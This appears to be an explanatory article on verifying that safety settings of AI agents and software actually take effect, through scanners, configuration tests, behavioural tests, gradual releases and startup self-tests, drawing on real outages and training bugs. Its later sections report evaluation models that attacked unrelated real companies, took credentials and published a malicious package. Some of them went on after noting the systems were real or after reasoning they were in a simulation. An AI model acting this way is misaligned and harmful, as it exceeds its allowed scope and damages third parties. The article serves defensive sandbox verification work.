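To be selected, a rule needed at least 50 findings that a second program could confirm or refute. The two programs had to agree on at least 97% of those findings, and a review had to uphold at least 80% of the repositories the rule flagged. One rejected rule flagged projects whose instruction files differed between AI assistants. The review upheld only 29 of its 71 cases, since people often write different instructions for different assistants on purpose. Dropping weak rules removed far more flags than judging cases one by one, and the judging was less certain. A language model decided the disputed cases, and one of the researchers agreed with 70.7% of the 157 outcomes they reviewed.

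The `find` command searches for files, and its `-exec` option runs another program on each file it finds, so the scanner treated general permission to use `find` as permission to run anything. This was a mistake, because Claude Code still asks the user before it runs `find` with `-exec` or `-delete`. Kapner and colleagues had written a second program to audit the scanner, and it reproduced 8,435 (98.7%) of the 8,547 findings it could decide. It also reproduced the mistaken findings, because the team had built the same misunderstanding into both programs. They found the mistake when they compared their rules with Anthropic's documentation, and correcting it removed 62 findings.

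A text rule is based on how the software handles a setting, so it can become outdated when the software changes. For example, a rule against `bypassPermissions` in project files now raises false alarms because current versions of Claude Code ignore the setting there.

The `find` mistake caused false alarms, which people can discover by investigating them. The opposite mistake leaves a dangerous setting unflagged. Kapner and colleagues did not review the unflagged cases, so the scanner's *recall*, or coverage, is unknown. They note that their rules leave out some build tools that run code and some permissions for the version-control program Git.

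### Running the software with the new settings

Most large programs come with thousands of tests, but the tests usually run on default settings, so they do little to check a company's own settings. *Ctest4J* (2024), a tool for Java programs, replaces the defaults with production values when the program loads its configuration, so existing tests run on the settings the company uses.

Sun and colleagues developed this method and converted existing tests from five cloud systems into 7,974 configuration tests. They recorded which settings each test reads, then varied the values to see whether the test still passed. If a test failed on a valid value because its author had assumed a different value, they stopped using the test for that setting. When an engineer changes a setting, only the tests that read it have to run.

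In one real case, a user of the HBase database changed a setting from 0.1 to 2, although it should be between 0 and 1. HBase did not check the range, so it accepted the value and slowed down. A configuration test failed because the program's work schedule differed from the expected one.

Sun and colleagues reproduced 64 failures that users had reported after changing a setting. The converted tests detected 51 of them, and 62 after the researchers rewrote some tests by hand. In 13 of the 64 cases, the new setting was valid but exposed a bug in the code. A rule that checks values can't catch such cases, but the tests caught 11 of the 13.

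The results were worse when the researchers planted 1,055 errors of their own and ran only the automatically converted tests, which missed 300. For 184 of these, no test ran the code that the error would have affected. For another 42, a test ran the code but did not check the changed result. The remaining 74 had no visible effect, because the program corrected the value or hid the consequences. In one example, the Hadoop file system could not use a path in its settings, so it switched off the feature that needed the path, wrote a line in a log for developers and kept running. A safeguard written the same way would fail open, and the test would still pass.

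The tests also ran on 92 configuration files from published software packages. Sun and colleagues report no false alarms, but 76 of the 85 values they classed as erroneous were correct in their original environment. These values failed because the test server lacked a certain file or address, or because the tests came from a newer version of the program. A company whose test machines differ from production would experience such failures as false alarms. Excluding slow tests, the average running time per file ranged from under two minutes for two of the systems to 48 minutes for HBase.

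The tests' main limitation for safety settings is that they mostly detect problems that raise an error. Of the 62 failures detected, 58 raised an error, three were found by a test that compared the program's behaviour with the expected behaviour, and one was found because the program hung. A disabled safeguard usually causes no error, so every invoice test passes with `action_filter: log_only`.

Lian and colleagues built Ciri, a quicker tool that asks a language model whether a settings file contains mistakes. Ciri gives the model the file, a few solved examples and relevant lines of the program's code. It asks several times and takes the most frequent answer. On 51 misconfigurations from Sun and colleagues' collection, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, found 45, while the automatically converted tests had found 41. Ciri took 10 to 70 seconds per file, compared with 20 to 230 minutes for the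 tests. It also caught values that the program had silently replaced with a default, which pass a test because nothing breaks.

However, it raised many false alarms. In a larger trial with planted errors, in which half the files were correct, only 45% of the settings that Claude 3 Opus flagged were wrong, on average across ten systems. Those models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. In 2025, *On Automating Configuration Dependency Validation via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* still described inaccuracies when language models checked settings that have to match across several technologies. Even a newer model could flag `human_approval: off` in the invoice company's file only if someone had given it the company's policy, because the program's documentation allows that setting.

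### Giving the safeguard something to stop

The pipeline can test a safeguard by running the new version with production settings on an isolated machine with a simulated bank, then trying to get past the safeguard.

| Input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A forbidden action | The filter blocks it and records the block |
| A permitted action | The agent carries it out |
| A connection to an outside address | The connection fails |
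| A payment that nobody has confirmed | The payment stays unsent |
| A planted suspicious record | The monitor reports it within five minutes |

The test includes a permitted action because a crashed program would also block the forbidden one. It checks the filter's record because safeguards overlap. If the forbidden action needs the internet, `network: none` stops it even with the filter off, and a test that didn't check the record would wrongly count this as the filter working.

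These tests catch the open edit and the renamed key, even if nobody foresaw that a developer might rename something. The pipeline must run them for changes to the agent program as well as to the settings file. They miss problems caused by differences between the test machine and production. For example, if the test copy of the monitor has its own password, the test passes even when the production password is out of date.

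Xiang and colleagues reduce that difference by using real production data to compare websites before and after a configuration change. Their test environment can read the production data but writes to a separate copy. Because the tool compares two configurations, nobody has to specify the correct result beforehand. The comparison took less than ten minutes on four of five real systems and 1.2 hours on a part of Wikipedia.

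Replaying users' past requests finds only what the logs cover. It worked well with Wikipedia's 18 years of access logs, but on a commercial company's system, where the logs covered 1.4 days, it revealed none of the effects of the planted changes.

A person still has to judge the differences. Besides the 168 vulnerabilities in public configurations, the tool listed 706 newly permitted kinds of access that it classed as less dangerous and left for an administrator to review. It separates the two groups with simple rules, such as checking for file names ending in `.sql`. Maintainers rejected eight of the reported vulnerabilities. Some said that the site ran only on an internal network or that the data was already public, which the tool could not detect.

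AI companies need the same kind of test for the *sandboxes*, or isolated environments, in which they evaluate models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations run in an outside organisation's environment. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake. Reading the instructions would not have revealed that this declaration was false.

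Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to examine the sandbox's configuration before a run and then have the model try to escape. People should supervise the attempt closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also recommends testing at length, because an evaluation may run thousands of times and a rare escape route will eventually turn up. A failed attempt is only limited evidence that the sandbox is secure, since a more capable model may succeed.

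### A reward with the wrong sign

Training an AI model also depends on settings and code that can be wrong without causing an error. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to write text that people preferred. They collected human judgments of sample texts, trained a second model to predict those judgments, and used its predictions as a reward. The training program then adjusted GPT-2 to increase this quantity:

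```
total reward = r - β × log(p_new / p_old)
```

Here *r* is the predicted human rating of a text, *p_new* is the probability that the model in training assigns to the text, and *p_old* is the probability that the original GPT-2 assigned to it. The second term, called the *KL penalty*, lowers the reward if the model in training favours texts that the original would hardly ever have written. This keeps the language natural. β sets the strength of the penalty.

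OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a refactoring, a rewrite of code meant to leave its behaviour unchanged, that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards the lowest possible ratings while keeping its English fluent. One possible explanation is that the first flip reversed the whole sum and the second restored the penalty's sign, leaving −*r* − β × log(*p_new* / *p_old*). Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem when it had finished.

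This change was indirect. The fault was in the code, so a rule on the settings file would have missed it. A configuration test that only checked for errors would also have missed it, because the training ran normally.

A behavioural test would have caught the error in seconds. In this test, the pipeline computes the total reward for two stored texts, one that people rated highly and one that they rated badly, and requires the first to score higher. The test has to use the final number that the training program receives, because the model that predicted the ratings may have been working perfectly. A separate test of the KL penalty would probably have passed, since the text stayed fluent. A short trial run would also have helped, because the model changed quickly.

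Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026, with far more to check. Its models learn in *training environments*, each of which sets a task and scores the result. The company tries not to train on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before its answer, because doing so could teach the model to hide how it really reasons. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought, and traced this to several misconfigurations in the environments' software.

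Anthropic had an automated review of all environments before and during training. But by the spring its teams were producing environments faster than the review could vet them, and people sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the software. Environments and rewards now have to follow an agreed specification, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, but that figure includes broken tasks and tasks on which a model could cheat, so it doesn't measure how many environments had wrong settings.

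A program can check whether a training environment follows the specification, just as it can check a settings file against a schema. But a pipeline examines only changes, so an environment that was faulty before the check existed stays in use until someone edits it. The freeze dealt with this gap. A company that introduces a new rule should check everything already in production against it once.

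A behavioural test could also look for accidental training on reasoning caused by the scoring program having access to the chain of thought. The pipeline would submit the same answer twice with different reasoning and check that the score stays the same.

### When the check itself is broken

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. According to their owner, now called Meta, engineers doing routine maintenance had issued a command to assess the capacity of the network that links its data centres. The command cut all of those links. Meta's tool for auditing such commands should have stopped it, but a bug in the tool let it through.

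Broken checks are hard to notice because a check that approves everything looks the same as a working check that has found no problems. Xiang and colleagues ran into this while making their tests faster. Websites usually decide whether to permit a request before carrying it out, so the researchers removed the code that carries requests out. Their first, simpler method also removed some of the permission checks. On three of the five systems, the tests then detected only about half of the changes the researchers had planted, and on Wikipedia they detected none. The researchers knew the tests had missed changes only because they had planted those changes themselves.

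The invoice company can do the same by keeping a set of bad settings files, one for each safeguard, and running them through the pipeline whenever someone changes a rule or the pipeline itself. If a bad file passes, the release stops. This would have exposed the rule that compared `human_approval` with the text `"off"`. It would have missed a mistake like the one about `find` if the same people had written both the rule and the test files, so the expected results should come from running the actual software.

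The pipeline should also require every check to run and pass. On GitHub, a job skipped because of a condition counts as successful, even if the main branch requires it to pass. If an engineer saves time by running the safety tests only when `production.yaml` changes, the renamed key could get through.

### The seven faults under automated checks

The table assumes that the company runs its behavioural tests for every change to the settings or the agent program.

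| Fault | Text rule | Configuration test | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open edit | Blocks it | Passes it, because `log_only` is a valid value | Blocks it |
| Indirect change | Passes it, unless a schema generated from the new code requires the new name | Blocks it only if the program reports an error for the missing value | Blocks it |
| Unreviewed change | Never sees it, unless the change goes through an admission controller | Never sees it | Never sees it |
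| Partial rollout | Passes it | Passes it, because the test machine runs the new version | Passes it, for the same reason |
| False declaration | Passes it | Catches it only if the program reports an error | Catches a safeguard that already fails on the test machine, but not a password that expires later |
| Forgotten bypass | Blocks further changes once the exception has expired | Passes it | Fails on every run until someone restores the safeguard or removes the test |
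| Approved mistake | Blocks it until the team changes the rule as well | Passes it | Blocks it only if a test covers the danger that everyone overlooked |

Whether an automated check catches a mistaken change that the team has approved depends largely on how the company words its tests. If a test requires that unconfirmed payments stay unsent, the team will delete it when they remove the confirmation step. They would still keep a test that no supplier can receive more than a fixed sum in a day without an employee's knowledge, and that test would fail when someone ran it with forty small payments that together exceeded the limit.

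## Would a gradual release reveal that a safeguard is off?

Test machines differ from production machines in their passwords, their traffic and sometimes their software. In a *gradual release*, also called a *canary release*, a company therefore installs a change on a few production machines first and compares them with the rest. If the first machines do worse, the release system withdraws the change before the others receive it. Whether it would withdraw a change that turns off a safeguard depends on what it measures.

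### Comparing the first machines with the rest

Suppose the invoice company installs a new settings file on server 1 and leaves the old one on servers 2 to 8. The release system waits for a fixed period, then compares the two groups. If server 1 is healthy, the system installs the new file on servers 2 and 3, and later on the other five. If not, it puts the old file back on server 1, which is called a *rollback*.

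At Meta, every change to code or configuration must pass such a system. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) explains that each check combines a measure, a limit and a list of the release phases in which it applies. The limit can be fixed, such as an error rate below 1%, or relative to machines without the change. Relative limits work better when traffic varies through the day, because a busy hour affects machines both with and without the change.

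New services at Meta start with default checks on processor load, memory, crashes and error rates, and most owners never changed these defaults. None of these checks shows whether a safeguard works, so a team that wants to know has to write its own.

Meta worked mainly on false alarms, because engineers stop investigating a check that often fires for no reason. It built a tool that replays a proposed check on 30 days of past data to show the owner which real faults and harmless changes it would have flagged. Within a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 randomly chosen failures by hand and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low. KL and colleagues do not report what share of bad changes the checks missed.

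Microsoft published figures for both several years earlier. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) described the system that monitored releases in Azure, the company's cloud service. Azure had more than 300 releases a day, so the hard part was deciding which one had caused a fault. The system treated a fault as evidence against every component recently installed on the same machine, with more weight for the newest. Faults of the same type from before the installation counted in the component's favour. One analysis looked at the first hour and could stop a release within about five minutes. A slower one covered 30 days, since some faults appear late. In one case, an update to network software crashed machines between 24 and 72 hours after installation.

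For software on the machines that host customers' programs, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in eight months of 2018, with a precision of 92.4%. The reported recall of 100% means that no bad release caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf may have missed smaller faults. For Azure's management services, it judged over 1,200 regional releases and raised 39 alarms. Two alarms were false, so precision was 37/39, or 94.9%. Gandalf also approved two faulty releases. Li and colleagues put recall at 99.8%, which matches the share of approved releases that turned out to be sound. Recall usually means the share of faults detected, which here is 37 of the 39 known faults, or 94.9%.

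These results apply to faults with symptoms. Gandalf's inputs were crashes, restarts, failed calls and performance data. If a release had switched off a filter without causing any failures, Gandalf would have approved it, and the approval would probably have counted as correct in the statistics.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

Configuration changes often skip gradual release. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that new software went first to employees, then to free users and growing shares of other customers, with automatic rollback. Settings went through a separate system that reached 90% of servers within seconds, because customers who block an attacker want the rule to work immediately.

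On November 18, 2025, this system distributed a bad file. The file lists the traits that Cloudflare's machine-learning classifier considers when it scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the fault to a change in database permissions, which made a query return duplicate rows. The duplicates pushed the file from its usual 60 or so traits to over the limit of 200, and the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles requests, crashed when it read the file. Most traffic recovered three hours after the first errors.

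Releasing a change gradually gives little protection if its output still goes everywhere at once. The database change was gradual, and this made the cause harder to find. A query generated the file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if the query ran on an updated part of the database. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

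Customers on the older version of the proxy saw no errors, but the classifier gave every request a score of zero, so customers with rules against bots would have turned away real visitors. A check that counts server errors would have passed this version. If the faulty score had instead marked every visitor as human, bots would have got through and probably nobody would have complained.

On December 5, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a larger memory buffer so its firewall could detect attacks on a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular web framework. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the new size. Engineers did not need the tool, and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off through the global settings system (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers had never used the switch on that type of rule, and it exposed an old bug in the older proxy. Requests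 making up about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes. Automatic alerts came within three minutes, but by then the change was everywhere.

Google had a similar outage in June 2025. According to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, Google had released new code region by region, but this did not reveal the fault because none of the policies in use triggered the faulty part. Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields triggered it, and Google's database copied that policy around the world within seconds.

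Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter on software engineering, argues that staged configuration is a lot of work, slows every release and makes little sense for smaller companies. That is reasonable advice about outages, but the invoice company has only eight servers and one settings file, so staging takes it little work, and a wrong setting could lose it money that it can't recover.

### Refusing a bad file, or carrying on without it

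Cloudflare declared its repair programme complete in May 2026. A new component called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it in steps, monitors the results and automatically rolls it back if problems appear. Teams can use it for a data file like November's or a switch like December's. Cloudflare also turned lessons from its incidents into mandatory engineering rules. AI reviewers flag code that breaks a rule, and a person must review that code before it merges. One rule forbids the command that crashed the proxy in November, except in tests and build scripts.

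If a server can't read a new file, it now keeps the previous one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no previous file is available, the bot classifier fails open, and requests pass without a proper score. Cloudflare argues that a website with weaker bot protection is better than no website. This is probably right for most of its customers. The company has said some services may let customers choose.

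However, failing open removes the errors that would otherwise stop a bad release. Cloudflare planned for the system to log the problem, which helps only if a health check counts those log entries. The release system could also measure what share of requests received a real score and withdraw the change if that share falls.

The invoice company has more reason to fail closed, since a few hours of unprocessed invoices do less damage than payments from an unfiltered agent. But stopping everything also creates a safety risk, because people look for ways around the stoppage. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had bypassed Cloudflare to stay online, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

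Keeping the previous file is safe only if that file is good. On October 29, 2025, Microsoft released a faulty configuration in stages across Azure Front Door, its network for delivering websites. Microsoft says the failure was delayed, so every health check passed. The faulty configuration spread worldwide and replaced the saved "last known good" copy. A company can avoid this by keeping several older versions and waiting to mark a version as good until it has run for as long as the longest delay the company has seen before a failure.

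People can also overrule a correct alarm. Twenty days earlier, Microsoft's protection system had blocked another bad configuration, but a manual override let it through. Microsoft has since reported that its repairs to configuration release are complete. In an earlier case involving Gandalf, a release manager bypassed the alarm after a team insisted that the failures had nothing to do with its update. When Gandalf raised the same alarm in the next group of regions, the team investigated and found that its update was at fault.

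### What server 1 would show

Suppose the open edit reaches server 1, so its filter now runs in `log_only` mode. Each server handles 1,000 agent actions a day, and one action in 1,000 is forbidden. The agent program counts a blocked action as an error, and the agent usually spends some time retrying. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Servers 2 to 8 (`enforce`) | Server 1 (`log_only`) |
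|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 actions | 5 | 4 |
| Average time per invoice | 40 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Processor load | 55% | 55% |
| Forbidden actions recorded, per 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Forbidden actions blocked, per 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Test actions blocked | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Server 1 has improved by the usual measures, so the release goes ahead. Even the number of filter records is no different, because `log_only` still records every match, so the fault is visible only in the last two rows.

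This gap extends beyond one company's choice of checks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on gradual releases has judged software by system measures or by how much people use it, and that gradual release has received little formal study for AI models whose data changes over time.

Each safeguard needs its own measure. The company can count refused connections for `network: none` and the records that arrive for the monitor. Human approval is the easiest to check because every payment needs a confirmation. A single payment without one proves that something is wrong, so the company would detect the renamed `human_approval` key at server 1's first payment.

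### How many actions are enough?

Blocked actions are rare, so server 1 could go a whole day without one even if its filter works. Let *p* be the share of actions that a working filter blocks, and *n* the number of actions server 1 has handled. If the actions are independent, the chance of seeing no blocks at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The company wants this chance to be at most 5% before it concludes that the filter is off:

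```
(1 - p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p) ≈ 3 / p
```

| Share of actions blocked | Actions needed | Time on server 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 300 days |

The 5% is also the false-alarm rate, so one harmless release in 20 would fail this check. To reduce that to one in 100, the company needs about 4.6/*p* actions, or 4,600 in the example.

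Common advice allows less time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that developers of applications built on language models send 5–10% of traffic to a new version and watch delays, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. Server 1 receives 12.5% of the company's traffic, or 2,000 actions in 48 hours. The probability that a working filter would block none of them is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%. If the company withdrew every release that had no blocks after two days, it would withdraw about one in seven harmless releases.

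A partly broken filter takes much longer to detect. Suppose an edit to the list of forbidden actions lets half of them through. After 20,000 actions, a working filter will have blocked 20 on average, and the damaged one 10. If the company withdraws the release when the filter has blocked 12 or fewer, it will detect the damage about 79% of the time and mistakenly withdraw about 4% of harmless releases. Server 1 needs 20 days to handle that many actions.

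The formula assumes that blocks are independent, but one badly formatted invoice may lead an agent to try the same forbidden action ten times, and those ten blocks provide little more evidence than one. The company should therefore count separate incidents, which means waiting even longer for enough data. Server 1 also needs the same mix of invoices as the other servers, or a difference in its suppliers could look like a broken filter.

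Waiting also allows real forbidden actions. With the filter off, server 1 lets through about *n* × *p* of them before the check can fail. Since *n* is about 3/*p*, that is about three, however rare forbidden actions are.

Test actions like those in the pipeline avoid the wait. The release system sends server 1 five actions that are forbidden but harmless, such as a payment from a dummy account, and a filter in `log_only` mode fails the test within seconds. A filter that misses half of all forbidden actions has a 0.5^5, or about 3%, chance of passing five randomly chosen tests. Unlike the pipeline tests, these use production's passwords, files and software version, but they still cover only the kinds of action that somebody thought to include.

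### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring the old file does not retrieve a payment that server 1 has already sent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that act on the outside world. A trial on part of the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises documents. An agent with more consequential tools also needs controls on its transactions and a procedure for repairing damage. The paper recommends that the trial have an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it. The company could hold server 1's payments in a queue until the test actions have passed.

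Even a release limited to a small share of traffic can do a lot of damage. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Meta that replay recorded requests through new software while some of its calls still reach production services. In one case, malformed data from an experiment stopped machines in a shared service until someone restarted them. A single bad request per machine can do this, so the damage depends on how many machines an experiment can reach. Meta limits that number and cancels experiments when a measure stays bad over several consecutive checks. In three months, its monitors cancelled about 5% of the experiments on one service. But Nadgowda and colleagues note that periodic checks can't prevent instant damage, so the receiving service has to reject bad input itself. The invoice company's equivalent is a payment limit at the bank, which applies whatever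 the agents' settings are.

Some faults never show up as a difference between server 1 and the rest. If the monitor's password has already expired on all eight servers, neither group sends reports, and only a check against a fixed minimum number of reports would reveal the problem. Server 8 runs the old version without a filter and is in the comparison group, so it makes a lack of blocks on server 1 look more normal. The operator's edit on server 5 bypasses the release system.

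When the company switches off human approval on purpose for the database move, the measures change, but the team expects unconfirmed payments and tells the release system to accept them. Five months later, there is no new release to compare. The team that drops approval by mistake also expects unconfirmed payments and tells the release system to accept them. Its release passes unless an agent happens to split a large payment during the trial and someone is counting payments per supplier.

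## What should a system verify and record when it starts?

A release system stops checking servers once the last one has the new settings. But servers keep restarting for months afterwards because of crashes, repairs and power cuts, and the program determines its settings again at each restart. Server 8, for example, came back from maintenance running an old version that had no filter.

Startup is a good time for a check because the agents have not begun any work. The program can report the mode specified in its settings file. With more effort, it can report its effective configuration, including the version of its code. It can also run *self-tests*, which repeat the pipeline's behavioural tests on the production machine.

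### What server 1 writes at startup

Most programs keep a *log*, a file to which they add a dated line for each event. Suppose the renamed `human_approval` key has slipped past review and the pipeline, and server 1 restarts one morning. Its log could contain these lines:

```
06:00:02  declared   action_filter=enforce  network=none
                     human_approval=required  monitor=on
06:00:03  effective  version=4  action_filter=enforce  network=none
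                     approval_policy=off (built-in default)  monitor=on
06:00:04  self-test  forbidden test action        blocked    PASS
06:00:05  self-test  connection to outside probe  refused    PASS
06:00:06  self-test  unconfirmed test payment     SENT       FAIL
06:02:41  self-test  planted suspicious record    reported   PASS
06:02:42  start refused
```

The declared mode looks correct because it repeats the settings file. The effective configuration shows the fault, but someone has to read that line to notice it, whereas the self-test detects the fault automatically. Only the planted record would reveal an expired monitor password.

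The system has to log its effective configuration from the same variables that the safeguards use. If a separate logging routine reads `human_approval` from the configuration file instead, it will print `required` even when payments are going out without confirmation.

Self-tests can also give wrong results. The network test tries to reach a *probe*, a server the company runs on the open internet for this purpose, and passes if the connection fails. If the probe is down, the test will pass even on a server with open internet access. To rule this out, a machine with internet access should contact the probe at the same moment and get an answer.

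### Comparing eight servers by hash

Comparing the hashes of eight such printouts is easier than reading them side by side. A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, and with a modern hash function, two different texts practically never share one.

Each server in the example computes one hash from its settings file and another from its code version, its effective values and the filter's list of forbidden actions. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

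| Servers | Version | Hash of the settings file | Hash of the effective configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, 6 and 7 | 4 | a41f90 | 7c1e09 |
| 5 | 4 | b02d77 | 19c4e6 |
| 8 | 3 | a41f90 | 5d83ab |

Server 8 has the correct file, so comparing files would not reveal the partial rollout. However, its effective configuration has a different hash because it runs the old program, which has no filter. On server 5, the file hash and the effective configuration hash both differ because the operator edited the file and restarted the program.

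The servers must list their settings in a fixed order and leave out anything that is supposed to differ between them, such as the server's name, or all eight hashes will differ. A hash also doesn't show what has changed, so the log needs the full values as well. Version 3 may be older than the startup log, in which case server 8 writes nothing. The program that collects the hashes therefore needs a list of all eight servers and must treat a missing line as a mismatch.

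If an unapproved edit reaches all eight servers, their hashes will match even though the configuration is wrong, so the company also needs an approved hash to compare them with. The pipeline can compute this hash when it prints the effective configuration for the reviewers. During a gradual release, both the old and new hashes are valid. The release system has to withdraw the old hash when the release ends, or server 8 will still pass the check with last month's approved configuration.

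### Seven evaluation runs with an open connection

For months, Anthropic and its contractor Irregular, an Israeli security company, ran tests in which the prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. A self-test could have exposed the error. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, which Anthropic uses to measure the hacking ability of its Claude models. In these exercises, a model must break into a machine on an invented network and retrieve a piece of secret text. Anthropic wrote the prompts, and Irregular built some of the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed it until Anthropic searched its old transcripts in July 2026.

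That search found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth, the earliest, which happened in January. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs.

In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target by giving it a duplicate network address. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model tried and failed eight times to leave the exercise, then looked for another way to finish it. It found an unrelated third party's machine, gained administrator access with a password from a file, and viewed one person's personal information. It also changed system settings to make access easier.

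Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the runs, all against the same victim. The invented target company shared its name with a real website's domain. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. It wrote in its reasoning in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

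Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions in its exercise that told employees to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there. After trying and failing to get money for a phone number, it eventually found a free email provider. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into its systems.

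The last model, an internal research model, could not reach its target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after it identified the machine as part of a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. When Anthropic later reran the model from points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

#### Could the models have checked for themselves?

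The models had plenty of evidence that the declaration was false. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded it was on a complete replica. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew its claims about what the models had believed. When Anthropic's researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5 that had not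 seen the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to see them as signs of a real system.

An agent in the middle of an exercise may interpret the evidence in whichever way lets it continue. This is a reason to leave verification to a separate, short program that opens a connection, records the result and has no exercise to finish.

#### What a connection test would have needed

Anthropic writes that carefully validating all internet access paths before the evaluations would have helped surface the problem sooner. The test has to cover every path because the open connection was on machines that Claude reached during the exercise. Testing only the machine where Claude started might have missed it.

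The models rarely misused the connection, which made the fault hard to find by watching them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports misuse in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A connection test doesn't depend on what a model later does, so it could have caught the fault on the first run. The seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, so a 30-second test would have added less than 0.1% to the shortest.

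Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* that the isolation controls had not been set up as intended and that the fix took less than a day. Anthropic did not discover the open connection until about six months after the January run.

Other customers had the same problem. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a misconfigured test at Irregular in which a model attacked a real website, again because of a shared name. Bloomberg also lists Meta and Google among the companies that disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests. Irregular maintains that the disclosures refer to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking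 postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents, and that outside readers cannot check the company's account. Irregular had not given a total. If a dated test result for every machine had been recorded at the start of each run, Irregular could have counted the affected runs by searching for failures.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, which may lead to an independent account. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. METR published a report on Anthropic on November 5, 2026, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is separate from this investigation.

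### Verification before every evaluation

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify isolation before each evaluation. By default, the environment may connect only to the model's API, and the API's access keys are kept outside the environment. The isolation check therefore has to show that this connection works and that all others fail.

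Anthropic also now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording becomes false if someone leaves a connection open, while the new instruction still applies. It is only a request to the model, so it doesn't replace the connection test.

Another rule is to confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another one. In at least six of the seven runs, the model had trouble reaching its intended target before it attacked a real one. A routine startup check would have the evaluator's program contact the target, confirm that it answers, and record the result.

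Anthropic also paused its own cyber evaluations and searched recent ones for similar faults. It found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems. It was also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. At the invoice company, such a control could be a launch program that compares the effective configuration with the approved one and starts no agents if a safeguard is missing.

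Less depends on the test if connections are blocked by default. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck recommends this for anyone who runs such evaluations. If two companies then misunderstand which of them should configure the network, the connection stays closed, and the evaluator finds out when something that needs it doesn't work.

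### Checking rarely used settings early

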